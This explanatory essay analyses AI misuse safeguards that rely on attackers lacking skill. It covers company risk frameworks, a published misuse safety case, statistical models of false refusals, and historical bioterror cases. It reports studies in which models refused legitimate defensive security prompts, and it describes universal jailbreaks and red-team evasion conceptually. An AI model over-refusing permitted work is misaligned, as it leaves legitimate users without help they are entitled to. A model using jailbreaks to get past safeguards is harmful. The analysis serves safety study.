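# Misuse safeguards that depend on skill, when legitimate and malicious users have similar abilities

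## What it means to gate on skill

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to prevent misuse, such as breaking into computers or developing biological weapons. Many of their safeguards, and many of the arguments that a model is safe enough to release, assume that would-be attackers lack expertise and will be stopped by missing knowledge, complicated tools or lack of practice. The assumption is attractive partly because a developer can seldom tell what a user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a programme for security professionals, gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may intend to repair the code or to attack a system that runs it.

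Those words could come from a beginner who has built a website for a family shop, a professional defender checking a hospital's software, or a criminal who has got hold of a company's code. Only the word "my" bears on who the sender is, and anyone can type it. In each case the right answer is a list of flaws, which the beginner and the defender would use to make repairs and the criminal would use to break in. Knowledge, tools or requests that serve both protective and harmful ends are usually called dual-use.

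The difficulty also arises outside software. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) discusses a biology question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and argues that its harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when a model refuses them, pairs individual queries, including one about lighting a fire without matches, with both a benign and a malicious motive.

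Asking users to explain themselves does not help much, because the explanation is only more text, which the model cannot check. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected real questions that people had put to chatbots. One user addressed the model as a security consultant and asked for a hundred browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". That reason may have been true. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention but kept the task, the refusal rate for those prompts fell from 21.8% to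 13.7%. They guess that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers often make them. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but an attacker can still make a false claim of authorisation without any effort.

### Four forms of skill gate

The senders may differ in what they can do with the answer. A list of flaws is of little use to a criminal who cannot turn any of them into a working attack. A developer who cannot observe a sender's purpose may therefore hope to use ability as a proxy for it. A skill gate is a safeguard that works only because the people it should stop lack some ability that the people it should admit either have or do not need. Skill gates come in four forms, and people have deliberately built only some of them.

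One way to gate on skill is to withhold knowledge or make it slow to find. Carter and Butchello (2026) describe an example from academic publishing in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Microsoft had tested whether AI-designed genetic sequences could slip past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, and the study team judged that some of its data and tools could help someone defeat those checks. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation put that material behind tiered access instead of publishing it openly. Similarly, some developers of biological AI models filter dangerous data out of a model's training. These measures are deliberate, but often they only delay misuse. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that when the missing data are public and anyone can download the model, such filtering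 slows or deters adversaries but does not block them outright. This kind of obstacle is called friction, meaning extra time, effort or difficulty that a safeguard adds for a user without making the task impossible.

Complicated tools can have the same effect without anyone having planned it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, but Carter and Butchello stress that not everyone can use a biological tool just because it is open. Running one takes computing resources and some technical expertise. Safety arguments rely on this complexity, but Carter and Butchello recommend that developers offer access through a hosted interface, partly because it lowers the expertise a user needs, and they want oversight of use to provide the protection. Righetti and colleagues warn that measures which assume "coding is hard" may not last long,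 now that AI agents write code for people who cannot.

Hands-on experience is also a barrier that people rely on but did not build. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, describes it as part of the small decisions and troubleshooting of laboratory work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, even though AI gives them easier access to biological information. But Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, call safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge flawed and fear that they create a false sense of security.

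The remaining form of skill gate is fully deliberate and reserves access for people who can prove expertise. For the riskier biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest that whoever controls access should check an applicant's publications, conference appearances or entry in ORCID, an international register of researchers. Wybitul proposes that users hold a biosafety certificate before a model answers high-risk questions about pathogens. These skill credentials show that a person has belonged to a profession, which is some evidence of good purpose, but they are much easier to get at a rich university. Carter and Butchello concede that measures of legitimacy often disadvantage newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, and they would accept a reasonable explanation in place of a publication record.

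People can strengthen a barrier they designed when it weakens. For example, a publisher can tighten the terms on a dataset, and a developer can ask for a better certificate. But no one designed the difficulty of laboratory work, and no one can restore it once machines or better instructions have made the work easier. The change may also go unnoticed.

### Skill against purpose

Security specialists have long treated ability and intent as separate quantities. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US standards institute NIST, has readers score an adversary's capability on one scale and intent on another. The capability scale runs from an adversary with very limited resources, expertise and opportunities to one with very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, who can keep up several coordinated attacks. Both scales apply only to adversaries, so even the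 lowest score for intent describes someone who wants to disrupt or deface. Judging a skill gate also requires considering people who mean no harm, because they face the gate too. A user is malicious if they aim to cause serious harm and legitimate otherwise, whatever their skill.

| | Legitimate purpose | Malicious purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | A vulnerability researcher at a security firm | A state-aligned hacking group |
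| Unskilled | A shopper who wants to know whether an app is safe | A small-time scammer who wants a phishing email polished |

All four kinds of people exist, and most of them already use chatbots. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI's security partners, who are skilled and legitimate, had complained that earlier models sometimes refused their dual-use questions. Kim and colleagues provide evidence about unskilled users. They found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy in a large public collection of chatbot conversations and read 450 of them closely. In 11.8% the user wanted some protective step, such as an opinion on whether the shopping app Temu is safe. In 6.9% the user wanted help with an attack, an exploit or a way around some restriction. These figures don't give the real proportions of good and bad users, since the researchers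 drew equal numbers from nine topics and could judge purpose only from the wording, but they show that inexpert people of both kinds use the same tool. Kim and colleagues also point out that a scammer may ask a model to improve a phishing email, while someone else asks the same model to draft a reply that wastes the scammer's time.

A skill gate separates the top row of the grid from the bottom row. The safeguard exists to separate the left column from the right. The one division can do the work of the other only if skill and purpose are correlated: most of the people with the relevant ability must be legitimate, and most of those without it must be either malicious or in no need of what lies behind the gate. The shopper loses nothing when a biology journal withholds a dataset. A student who has to defend a live server that afternoon, or a newcomer to virology with no publications, does need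 the help, and has no more skill to show than a novice attacker. (A novice is a person with little or no experience in the field in question.)

Much of the official concern is about the bottom right of the grid. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A skill gate may well stop such novices. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on policy for offensive AI in hacking, accepts that the expertise barrier is real for the median actor but calls it "largely irrelevant" for the state-aligned groups and organised criminals whom such policy targets. A skill gate can therefore stop honest beginners while letting capable attackers through. How badly it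 fails depends on how much the skill ranges of legitimate and malicious users overlap.

### Errors, uplift and other ways to gate

A false refusal turns away a legitimate user, and a false acceptance lets a malicious one through. Wybitul calls these over-refusal and under-refusal. In the student competition every refusal was false, and Campbell and colleagues counted 291 of them, or 12.2% of the prompts. Some students could presumably rephrase a question and try again, so a refusal would only slow them down, but an automated defensive agent may not be able to retry.

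A safeguard that blocks fewer harmless requests tends to miss more harmful ones, and vice versa. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports tests of detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. With thresholds set on other data, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched with harmful ones. Another set of detectors blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* suggests adding authenticated evidence from outside the conversation, such as a user's role or authorisation.

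A further term, uplift, describes what an AI model adds to a person's ability. It is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word carries no verdict of its own, since whether a gain in ability is good or bad depends on who benefits and to what end. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to measure uplift as a ratio,

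U = (performance of the person with AI) ÷ (performance of the person alone),

so that a value of 1 means no gain and a value of 5 means a fivefold one. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it flatters low starting points. Suppose a novice can complete 2% of a task alone and 10% with a model, while an expert goes from 60% to 90%. The novice's ratio is 5 and the expert's only 1.5, yet the expert has gained far more of the task and is much nearer to finishing it. For a skill gate both numbers matter, since the gate gives way when a person's final ability crosses whatever level the task demands. A model that lifts honest novices over that level will lift malicious ones too, unless something other than skill tells them apart.

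Developers have three broad ways to decide who gets help. Identity gating is based on the user's verified identity. Intent gating is based on the apparent purpose of a request or pattern of use. It often relies on a misuse classifier, an automated system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Capability gating is based on ability, and involves either limiting what the model will do or asking users to prove their skill.

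In practice companies mix these categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough alone, because attack and defence often draw on the same knowledge and techniques. Four months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) tied risk to the user, trust signals about the user and the level of access, as well as to the model. A single check can also combine categories. Carter and Butchello's list for the riskier biological tools includes both a government identity card, which shows who the applicant is, and a publication record, which shows what the applicant can do. A person planning harm might have both.

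## The case for counting on attackers' lack of expertise

A skill gate that lets capable attackers through may still be worth having if incapable ones account for most of the danger that AI adds. Developers make this argument chiefly about chemical and biological weapons. Its premises and conclusion are:

1. Most people who want to cause mass harm lack expertise.
2. Causing mass harm takes expertise, and people gain expertise slowly.
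3. For someone without expertise, an AI model would be the cheapest substitute.
4. Experts rarely want to cause mass harm, or would gain little from AI if they did.
5. Therefore, denying AI help to novices removes most of the risk that AI adds.

The premise that most people who want to cause mass casualties are untrained rests mainly on how few people have trained in virology or weapons chemistry. It holds unless training makes people more likely to want mass casualties. Nobody can check the premise well. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons highly uncertain, because historical and empirical data are lacking. People who get as far as serious planning are also more likely than those who only want to cause harm to have some relevant ability, or to know someone who does.

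The claim that attackers need expertise is easiest to defend for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, points out that building a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of classified knowledge, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. A pathogen needs no fissile material, so in biology the argument depends more on know-how. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier the need for know-how is, and laboratory trials have begun to measure it. But a trial of individuals working alone can't settle the question, because a group may be able to recruit someone who already has the know-how.

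An attacker who tries to recruit an expert risks being refused or reported to the police, and earning a degree takes years. A chatbot costs little and is available at any hour, which is the main reason to think AI would be the cheapest substitute for expertise. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's concern that its models would soon provide "novice uplift" in creating dangerous weapons. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes this help as advice that resembles a conversation with a specialist, is accurate enough for successful troubleshooting, and is hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals.

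However, a novice whom one company turns away can try another. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google allows for this, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic worries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

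The companies' choice of baseline makes it harder to judge what a refusal achieves. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps a model from looking harmless merely because every competitor has improved too. However, how much one company's refusal hinders a novice depends on what else the novice could use today.

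The premise about experts is that they have little motive to attack and little need for a model's help. They have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice odd behaviour, and they already know much of what a model could tell them. OpenAI accordingly puts a model that gives experts minor uplift, or lowers barriers for them, in the lowest of its three CBRN risk tiers. But *Risky Business*, an analysis of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists both "expert enhancement" and novice uplift as ways to misuse the product, and credits OpenAI with identifying both. Expertise is also narrow. A microbiologist who has never handled a particular pathogen has gaps that a model might fill, and is more likely than a novice to notice when the model is wrong.

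An example with invented numbers shows how the conclusion depends on these premises. Suppose that 95 novices and five experts each attempt an attack, and that without AI a novice has a 0.1% chance of success and an expert 10%. The experts then account for 0.5 of the 0.595 expected successes. If a model raises the novices' chance to 1% and the experts' to 12%, it adds 0.855 expected successes among novices and 0.1 among experts. Novices account for about nine-tenths of the added risk, and the conclusion holds. If the model raises the experts' chance to 30% instead, it adds 1.0 among experts, and denying help to novices removes less than half of the added risk. The two cases differ only in how much the model helps experts, so a developer who has tested only novices can't tell which case applies.

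### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had money, determination and trained scientists. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had been a graduate researcher at Kyoto University, and its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Between 1990 and 1995, members repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known casualties. The anthrax they released in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain that doesn't cause disease in people. They were more successful with the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. The death toll was still far below what the group had hoped for.

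Aum Shinrikyo's leaders deliberately recruited science graduates, which counts against the premise that people who want mass harm lack expertise. But several years and a large budget didn't turn those graduates into competent weapon makers, which supports the premise that expertise is hard to acquire. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011) and concluded that chemical weapons had been more accessible to the group than biological ones. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

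Aum is a difficult case for the premise that experts gain little from AI. Endo had training in biology, yet he failed at the particular tasks he took on. A capable adviser might have spotted his mistakes. People like Endo, who have general training but lack the specific skill they need, may gain more from a model than complete beginners, who would not know what to do with a correction. One movement can't show how common such people are, and Japanese police broke up Aum's weapons programme three decades ago. But a developer who divides attackers into helpless novices and self-sufficient experts overlooks people with partial expertise.

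The anthrax letters of 2001 bear more directly on experts' motives. In September and October of that year, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who held a security clearance and had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

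No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that it was not possible to establish where the spores came from using the scientific evidence alone, and that the genetic link to a flask in Ivins' keeping was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the validation and statistics behind the FBI's genetic tests. Some of Ivins' colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores at work without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another former Fort Detrick scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Investigators, however, pointed to circumstantial evidence against Ivins, including long hours in the laboratory at night that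 he could not explain to their satisfaction.

Despite these doubts, the sender was probably an expert of some kind, because preparing the spores took laboratory skill. The letters are also evidence of a vetting failure, but only if Ivins sent them. A panel of behavioural experts that reviewed his medical records concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance.

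It is unclear whether the sender wanted mass casualties. Some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, and the Justice Department theorised that Ivins hoped to revive interest in his vaccine programme. An expert was willing to kill, but perhaps not on the scale the argument is about. The sender also succeeded without AI, so the case is not evidence of how much a model would have helped.

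### Novices and experts in company policy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds for their models. Each company promises stronger safeguards if it finds that a model has reached a threshold, so the wording of the threshold determines whose abilities count in that assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The table compares its biological and chemical thresholds with the nearest equivalents in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the April 2026 version of Google's.

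| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic training | High: the model meaningfully helps "novices" create known threats | The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make weapons capable of catastrophic damage | No skill level; the threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources |
| Experts and well-funded teams | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | The model stands in for a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team that is developing novel weapons | No separate threshold |
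| State programmes | No separate threshold | No separate weapons threshold | No separate threshold |

OpenAI counts anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" as a novice, not only complete beginners. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A trained person who wants to make a known agent, like Aum's scientists or, on the FBI's account, Ivins, falls between these two thresholds. In practice, such a person would face the safeguards built for novices, but only once the model had become useful enough to novices for OpenAI to switch them on.

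The threshold for novices is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The one novice in ten thousand might be an unusually gifted amateur who needed little help, whereas a model that enabled every novice would have made expertise unnecessary.

Anthropic's policy describes skilled attackers in more detail. A well-resourced team might be, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Anthropic calls this scarce expertise the primary barrier to novel weapons, so it accepts that attackers need expertise but rejects the idea that only novices lack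 it. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to track the threat more closely. In March 2025, the company had added a threshold for uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. The weapons thresholds in the July 2026 policy don't mention states, although a small state programme could fit the description of a well-resourced team. The policy's threshold for AI that automates research does mention states backing a team of users.

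Google sorts attackers by resources instead of skill, although a rich group may be incompetent, as Aum was in biology, and a poor one may include a good scientist. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm, with the same class of actors in mind. Google also argues that the actors who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be able to steal the model, so it doesn't recommend the highest levels of security. This seems right about those actors, but a more capable thief could pass the model on to them. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff, but Ivins, if he was guilty, got past controls of this kind. Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, said that none of the company's models had yet reached the critical level in biology, according to Axios' *Google bets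 that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking don't specify the user's level of skill. A model is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was preparing. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. An attacker needs only to give such a model a goal, because the model has the skill to carry it out. Safeguards can still keep novices from getting access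 to the model, but they can't rely on novices' incompetence once they have it.

### A safety case built around novices

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published version of the argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer has a model that could, without safeguards, meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the safeguards keep the risk below a chosen limit.

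Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. This is stricter than OpenAI's definition, which admits people with basic technical training and sets no limit on money. A misuse attempt begins to count once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. The developer then estimates two things. The time-cost curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work. The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how long novices will keep going before they give up, so the payment is in time. Multiplying the chance of success at each length of time by the share of novices who stop there, and adding up the results, gives the average chance of success. In symbols the yearly risk is

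R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that novices invest. The developer computes R for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, evidently by mistake, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for that case.)

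Safeguards enter the calculation as friction. A red team, meaning people whom the developer pays to attack its own system, tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. The developer assesses account bans separately and adds the time that an attacker would lose to them. If a novice can make Q useful requests per day with an unguarded model, then r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same progress as before but arrives later:

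p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Some novices will give up before they reach their goal. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and that every month of useful work with the model requires two more months of evading its safeguards. A novice willing to spend three months then gets only one month of useful work. These numbers, like the others in this table, are invented.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
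|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |

The expected number of successes per year is 0.024 without AI, 0.345 with the unguarded model and 0.07 with safeguards. The unguarded model adds 0.321 successes and the guarded one adds 0.046, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the added risk without making an attack impossible for anyone. Most of the remaining risk comes from the few people who are prepared to spend a year, so a developer who underestimated their number would underestimate the risk.

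The calculation covers only novices. Clymer and colleagues' outline of a safety case includes the explicit claim that the model adds no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along the pathway under study. The developer would support this claim with experts' interpretation of capability test results. If the model also helps trained people or groups with larger budgets, the calculation leaves out the harm they might do. It would have left out Aum, which had both trained members and a larger budget.

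Another claim that can fail against skilled attackers is that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novice attackers and have similar resources. The developer supports this by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying them large sums when they succeed. The claim is plausible for novices but may be false for a professional hacking group, in which case the measured evasion times overstate how long the group would need. If attackers in the example needed only a tenth of the measured time, those willing to spend a year would get ten months of useful work instead of four. The expected number of successes would rise to about 0.28 a year, based on linear interpolation between the invented success rates, and the safeguards would remove only about a fifth of the added risk.

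That calculation concerns skill at getting past safeguards, which differs from skill at making weapons. A trained microbiologist may be no better than a novice at deceiving a misuse classifier, but may need only a few answers where the novice needs hundreds, and may already be partway through the work. The model then fails for a different reason, because Clymer and colleagues assume that success takes at least two weeks and that AI affects the risk only through time. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious enough. They also concede that such a safety case is hard to defend when a few requests can lead to significant harm.

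Novices can also rely on other people's skill. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works for almost any question. One talented person can find a universal jailbreak and publish it, and then thousands of unskilled people can use it. Comparing the average red-team member with the average novice would miss this. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, let its members search the internet and black markets as a novice could, and require the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, which used example numbers, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. The developer would have much less time if an expert needed only one more answer.

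*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies similar reasoning to the developer's own tests. On a naive view, if the developer's staff cannot cause simulated harm with a model, outsiders cannot cause real harm either. The paper adds that an attacker may try much harder than the staff, and proposes to compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them to attack. Anthropic has a more demanding standard in its plans for AI that automates research. It wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are collectively. Comparing the team with all the participants together, rather than with the average participant, accounts for a single gifted outsider, provided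 that person would rather claim the bounty than keep the jailbreak.

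## What overlapping abilities do to any gate

Clymer and colleagues' formula for risk has no term for the legitimate users whom a safeguard turns away. The number a skill gate turns away depends on how much the abilities of legitimate and malicious users overlap, and a simple model shows how quickly that number grows.

Suppose that skill in each group follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that the two curves are equally wide. Their width is measured in standard deviations: about two-thirds of a group lies within one standard deviation of its average. The average legitimate user is d standard deviations more skilled than the average malicious user. The gate admits everyone above a threshold, which its designer sets high enough to stop 90% of malicious users. That point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the malicious average, so the share of legitimate users admitted is

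Φ(d − 1.28),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. The table gives the results for five values of d. They are an illustration, not measurements of any real population, and the last column assumes 100 malicious users in a million.

| Gap between the averages (d) | Malicious users less skilled than the average legitimate user | Legitimate users admitted | Legitimate users refused for each malicious user stopped |
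|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 96% | about 480 |
| 2 | 98% | 76% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 84% | 39% | about 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% | about 8,700 |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | about 10,000 |

At d = 1, the gate refuses 61% of legitimate users, even though the average legitimate user is more skilled than 84% of malicious users. This is because a threshold high enough to stop 90% of malicious users is above the legitimate average. At d = 0, the gate admits 10% of each group.

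Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a larger d reduces both. At d = 1, raising the threshold to stop 99% of malicious users cuts the share of legitimate users admitted from 39% to 9%. If the threshold is lowered to admit 90% of legitimate users, the gate stops only 39% of malicious ones.

The trade-off looks worse when malicious users are rare. If 100 of a million users are malicious and d = 1, the gate stops 90 of them and refuses about 611,000 legitimate users, or roughly 6,800 for each malicious user stopped. It admits about 389,000 legitimate users and ten malicious ones, so the malicious share falls from one in 10,000 of all users to about one in 39,000 of those admitted. Even at d = 3, the gate refuses about 480 legitimate users for each malicious one it stops.

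Whether stopping a malicious user justifies refusing that many legitimate ones depends on what the gate protects. If each refusal costs a legitimate user $10 in lost time, stopping one malicious user at d = 1 costs about $68,000. That would be cheap if the person had even a small chance of causing a deadly epidemic, but absurd if they wanted a phishing email polished. The ten malicious users who get through are also the ten most skilled, so stopping 90% of malicious users probably removes less than 90% of the danger.

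### When assistance raises skill

At d = 2, the gate admits 10% of malicious users and 76% of legitimate ones. If an AI model raises everyone's skill by one standard deviation, the gap between the groups stays the same, but with an unchanged threshold the gate admits 39% of malicious users and 96% of legitimate ones. The designer can restore the original figures by raising the threshold by one standard deviation. An undesigned barrier, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, can't be adjusted this way, so equal assistance for everyone reduces false refusals and increases false acceptances.

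The effect is larger when assistance helps novices most. If the model moves each person halfway towards an expert level three standard deviations above the malicious average, the average malicious user gains 1.5 standard deviations and the average legitimate user only 0.5. At the old threshold, 67% of malicious users and 99% of legitimate users then get through.

If the designer could move the threshold and measure skill perfectly, the gate would still work as well as before, because everyone has kept their place in the ranking. But real test results also depend on luck. Suppose that luck accounted for 36% of the variance in each group's results before the model arrived. The model halves the differences in skill but not the effect of luck, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 2 to about 1.4 standard deviations of the test results. A gate that still stops 90% of malicious users then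 admits 54% of legitimate users instead of 76%. If the model does the whole task, the user's own skill no longer affects the result, and the gate works no better than it does at d = 0.

A trial that finds large uplift among novices and little among experts is therefore evidence that the gap between them is closing, even if the novices remain weaker.

### When a costly hurdle separates two groups

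Economics has a related result about requirements that people can meet at a cost. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is and use education as a sign of it. In its main example, employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker one-half. If employers require between one and two units, only the more productive workers find the education worth its cost. If a unit cost both groups the same, no requirement could separate them, because any requirement worth meeting for one group would be worth meeting for the other.

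In Spence's example both groups gain the same amount by clearing the hurdle. Legitimate and malicious users may not. Let B be the most that a user would pay, in money or time, to get through, and let c be what each unit of the hurdle costs that user. A hurdle of height h admits legitimate users and deters malicious ones only if

B(malicious) ÷ c(malicious) < h < B(legitimate) ÷ c(legitimate).

When both groups value access equally, this reduces to Spence's condition that the hurdle must be more burdensome for the unwanted group. When malicious users value access ten times as much as legitimate users do, the hurdle must be more than ten times as burdensome for them.

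Determination can therefore offset a lack of skill. Suppose a form of friction takes a legitimate beginner one hour to get past and a less skilled attacker three. The beginner, who wants to repair a shop's website, will spend at most two hours, while the attacker will spend up to 40. To deter the attacker, the developer would have to make the task more than 13 times as long, and the beginner would give up once it more than doubled. These numbers are invented, but someone planning a serious crime may well be more patient than someone with a passing question.

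A patient user can also practice and try again. Someone with a 10% chance of passing on each try has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in 22 tries, if the tries are independent. Often they are not, because a person who lacks a particular skill will fail for the same reason every time. A designer can limit the number of tries, but the limit also shuts out honest beginners who need more.

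A skill credential separates legitimate users from malicious ones only if malicious users find it harder to get, relative to how much they value access, than legitimate users do.

### Child-resistant packaging

Child-resistant packaging is a gate on ability, and regulators have published test results for both the young children it is meant to keep out and the adults it is meant to let in. The children, unlike malicious users, mean no harm. The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires packages for certain medicines and household chemicals to be significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly".

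In the original test, 200 children between 42 and 51 months old, tested in pairs, had five minutes to open a package. A tester then showed any pair that had not succeeded how to do it, told them they could use their teeth, and gave them five more minutes. A package passed if at least 85% of the children failed before the demonstration and at least 80% still had not opened it by the end. The test therefore measured resistance to children both with and without help. In the adult test, 100 people aged 18 to 45 had five minutes, and at least 90% had to open the package and close it properly.

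In the model, a package that just met the final mark for children and the mark for adults would have a d of about 2.1. But the adult panel left out everyone over 45, which hid the overlap between older adults' abilities and children's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administers the Act, had also tested packages on older people. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) reports that the two hardest packages scored 95.3% and 92.5% with people aged 18 to 45, and so passed, but only 79.8% and 76.8% with people aged 51 to 70. If the second of these packages kept out exactly 80% of children, d was about 2.3 for the younger adults and 1.6 for the older ones.

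Even among 800 younger adults, aged 18 to 45, between 22% and 64% called typical reclosable packages difficult to use, depending on the type. Five minutes was also probably far longer than most people would spend on a bottle at home.

Many adults responded by disabling the gate, so a false refusal of an adult could lead to a false acceptance of a child. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 said they left child-resistant caps off, and 42% of them gave difficulty as the reason. Difficulty was also the reason given by 43% of the 389 who moved the contents to another container and 59% of the 232 who fitted an ordinary cap. In a study of about 2,000 cases in which children had swallowed medicine, 18% of the reclosable containers had a cap that was off or loose beforehand. In another study, 16% of the prescription medicines that children swallowed belonged to a grandparent.

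This is why the CPSC changed the adult test in 1995. In a January statement on the vote, chairman Ann Brown argued that caps do not protect children if adults leave them off because they are too hard to use. CPSC (1995) announced a panel of people aged 60 to 75. Manufacturers objected, and the final rule in July set the range at 50 to 70. Half of the 100 adults must be 60 or older. Each has five minutes to open a package and then one minute to open and properly close another, and 90% must manage both. People with an obvious disability do not take part, and products that need metal containers or aerosol cans kept the younger panel.

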